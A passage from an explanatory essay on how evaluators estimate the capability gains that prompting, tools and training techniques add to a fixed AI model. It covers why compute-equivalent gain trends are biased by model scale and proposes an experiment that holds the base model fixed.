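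This matters because the evaluator's model stays the same size, while the techniques in the trend came from tests on successively larger models. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the resulting bias for training methods with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP one year and another, using a new recipe, with 3 × 10^25 FLOP the next. The old recipe would need 10^26 FLOP to match the second model, so the new recipe appears to cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.3. If the company had used only 10^25 FLOP with the new recipe, the old one would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match it, a factor of 2.5. The rest of the apparent progress came from using the new recipe at a larger scale.

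The same reasoning applies to prompts and tools. The SaferAI trend overstates what newer techniques would add to a model released years ago if those techniques help mainly larger models. But tests on newer models understate the older model's gain if newer models benefit less because training has already absorbed the benefit. Lifland and colleagues also think total CEG can't grow forever on a fixed model. They consider it practically impossible for any later technique to make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, which would cap GPT-2's total CEG on that task.

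They propose holding the base model fixed, applying many techniques to it separately and in combination, and recording the scores without converting them into compute. That experiment would measure what an evaluator needs to know. Running it on an old model, first with the techniques available at its release and then adding those invented since, would show how large a margin would have been needed. Repeating it on models of several sizes would show how that margin depends on scale.
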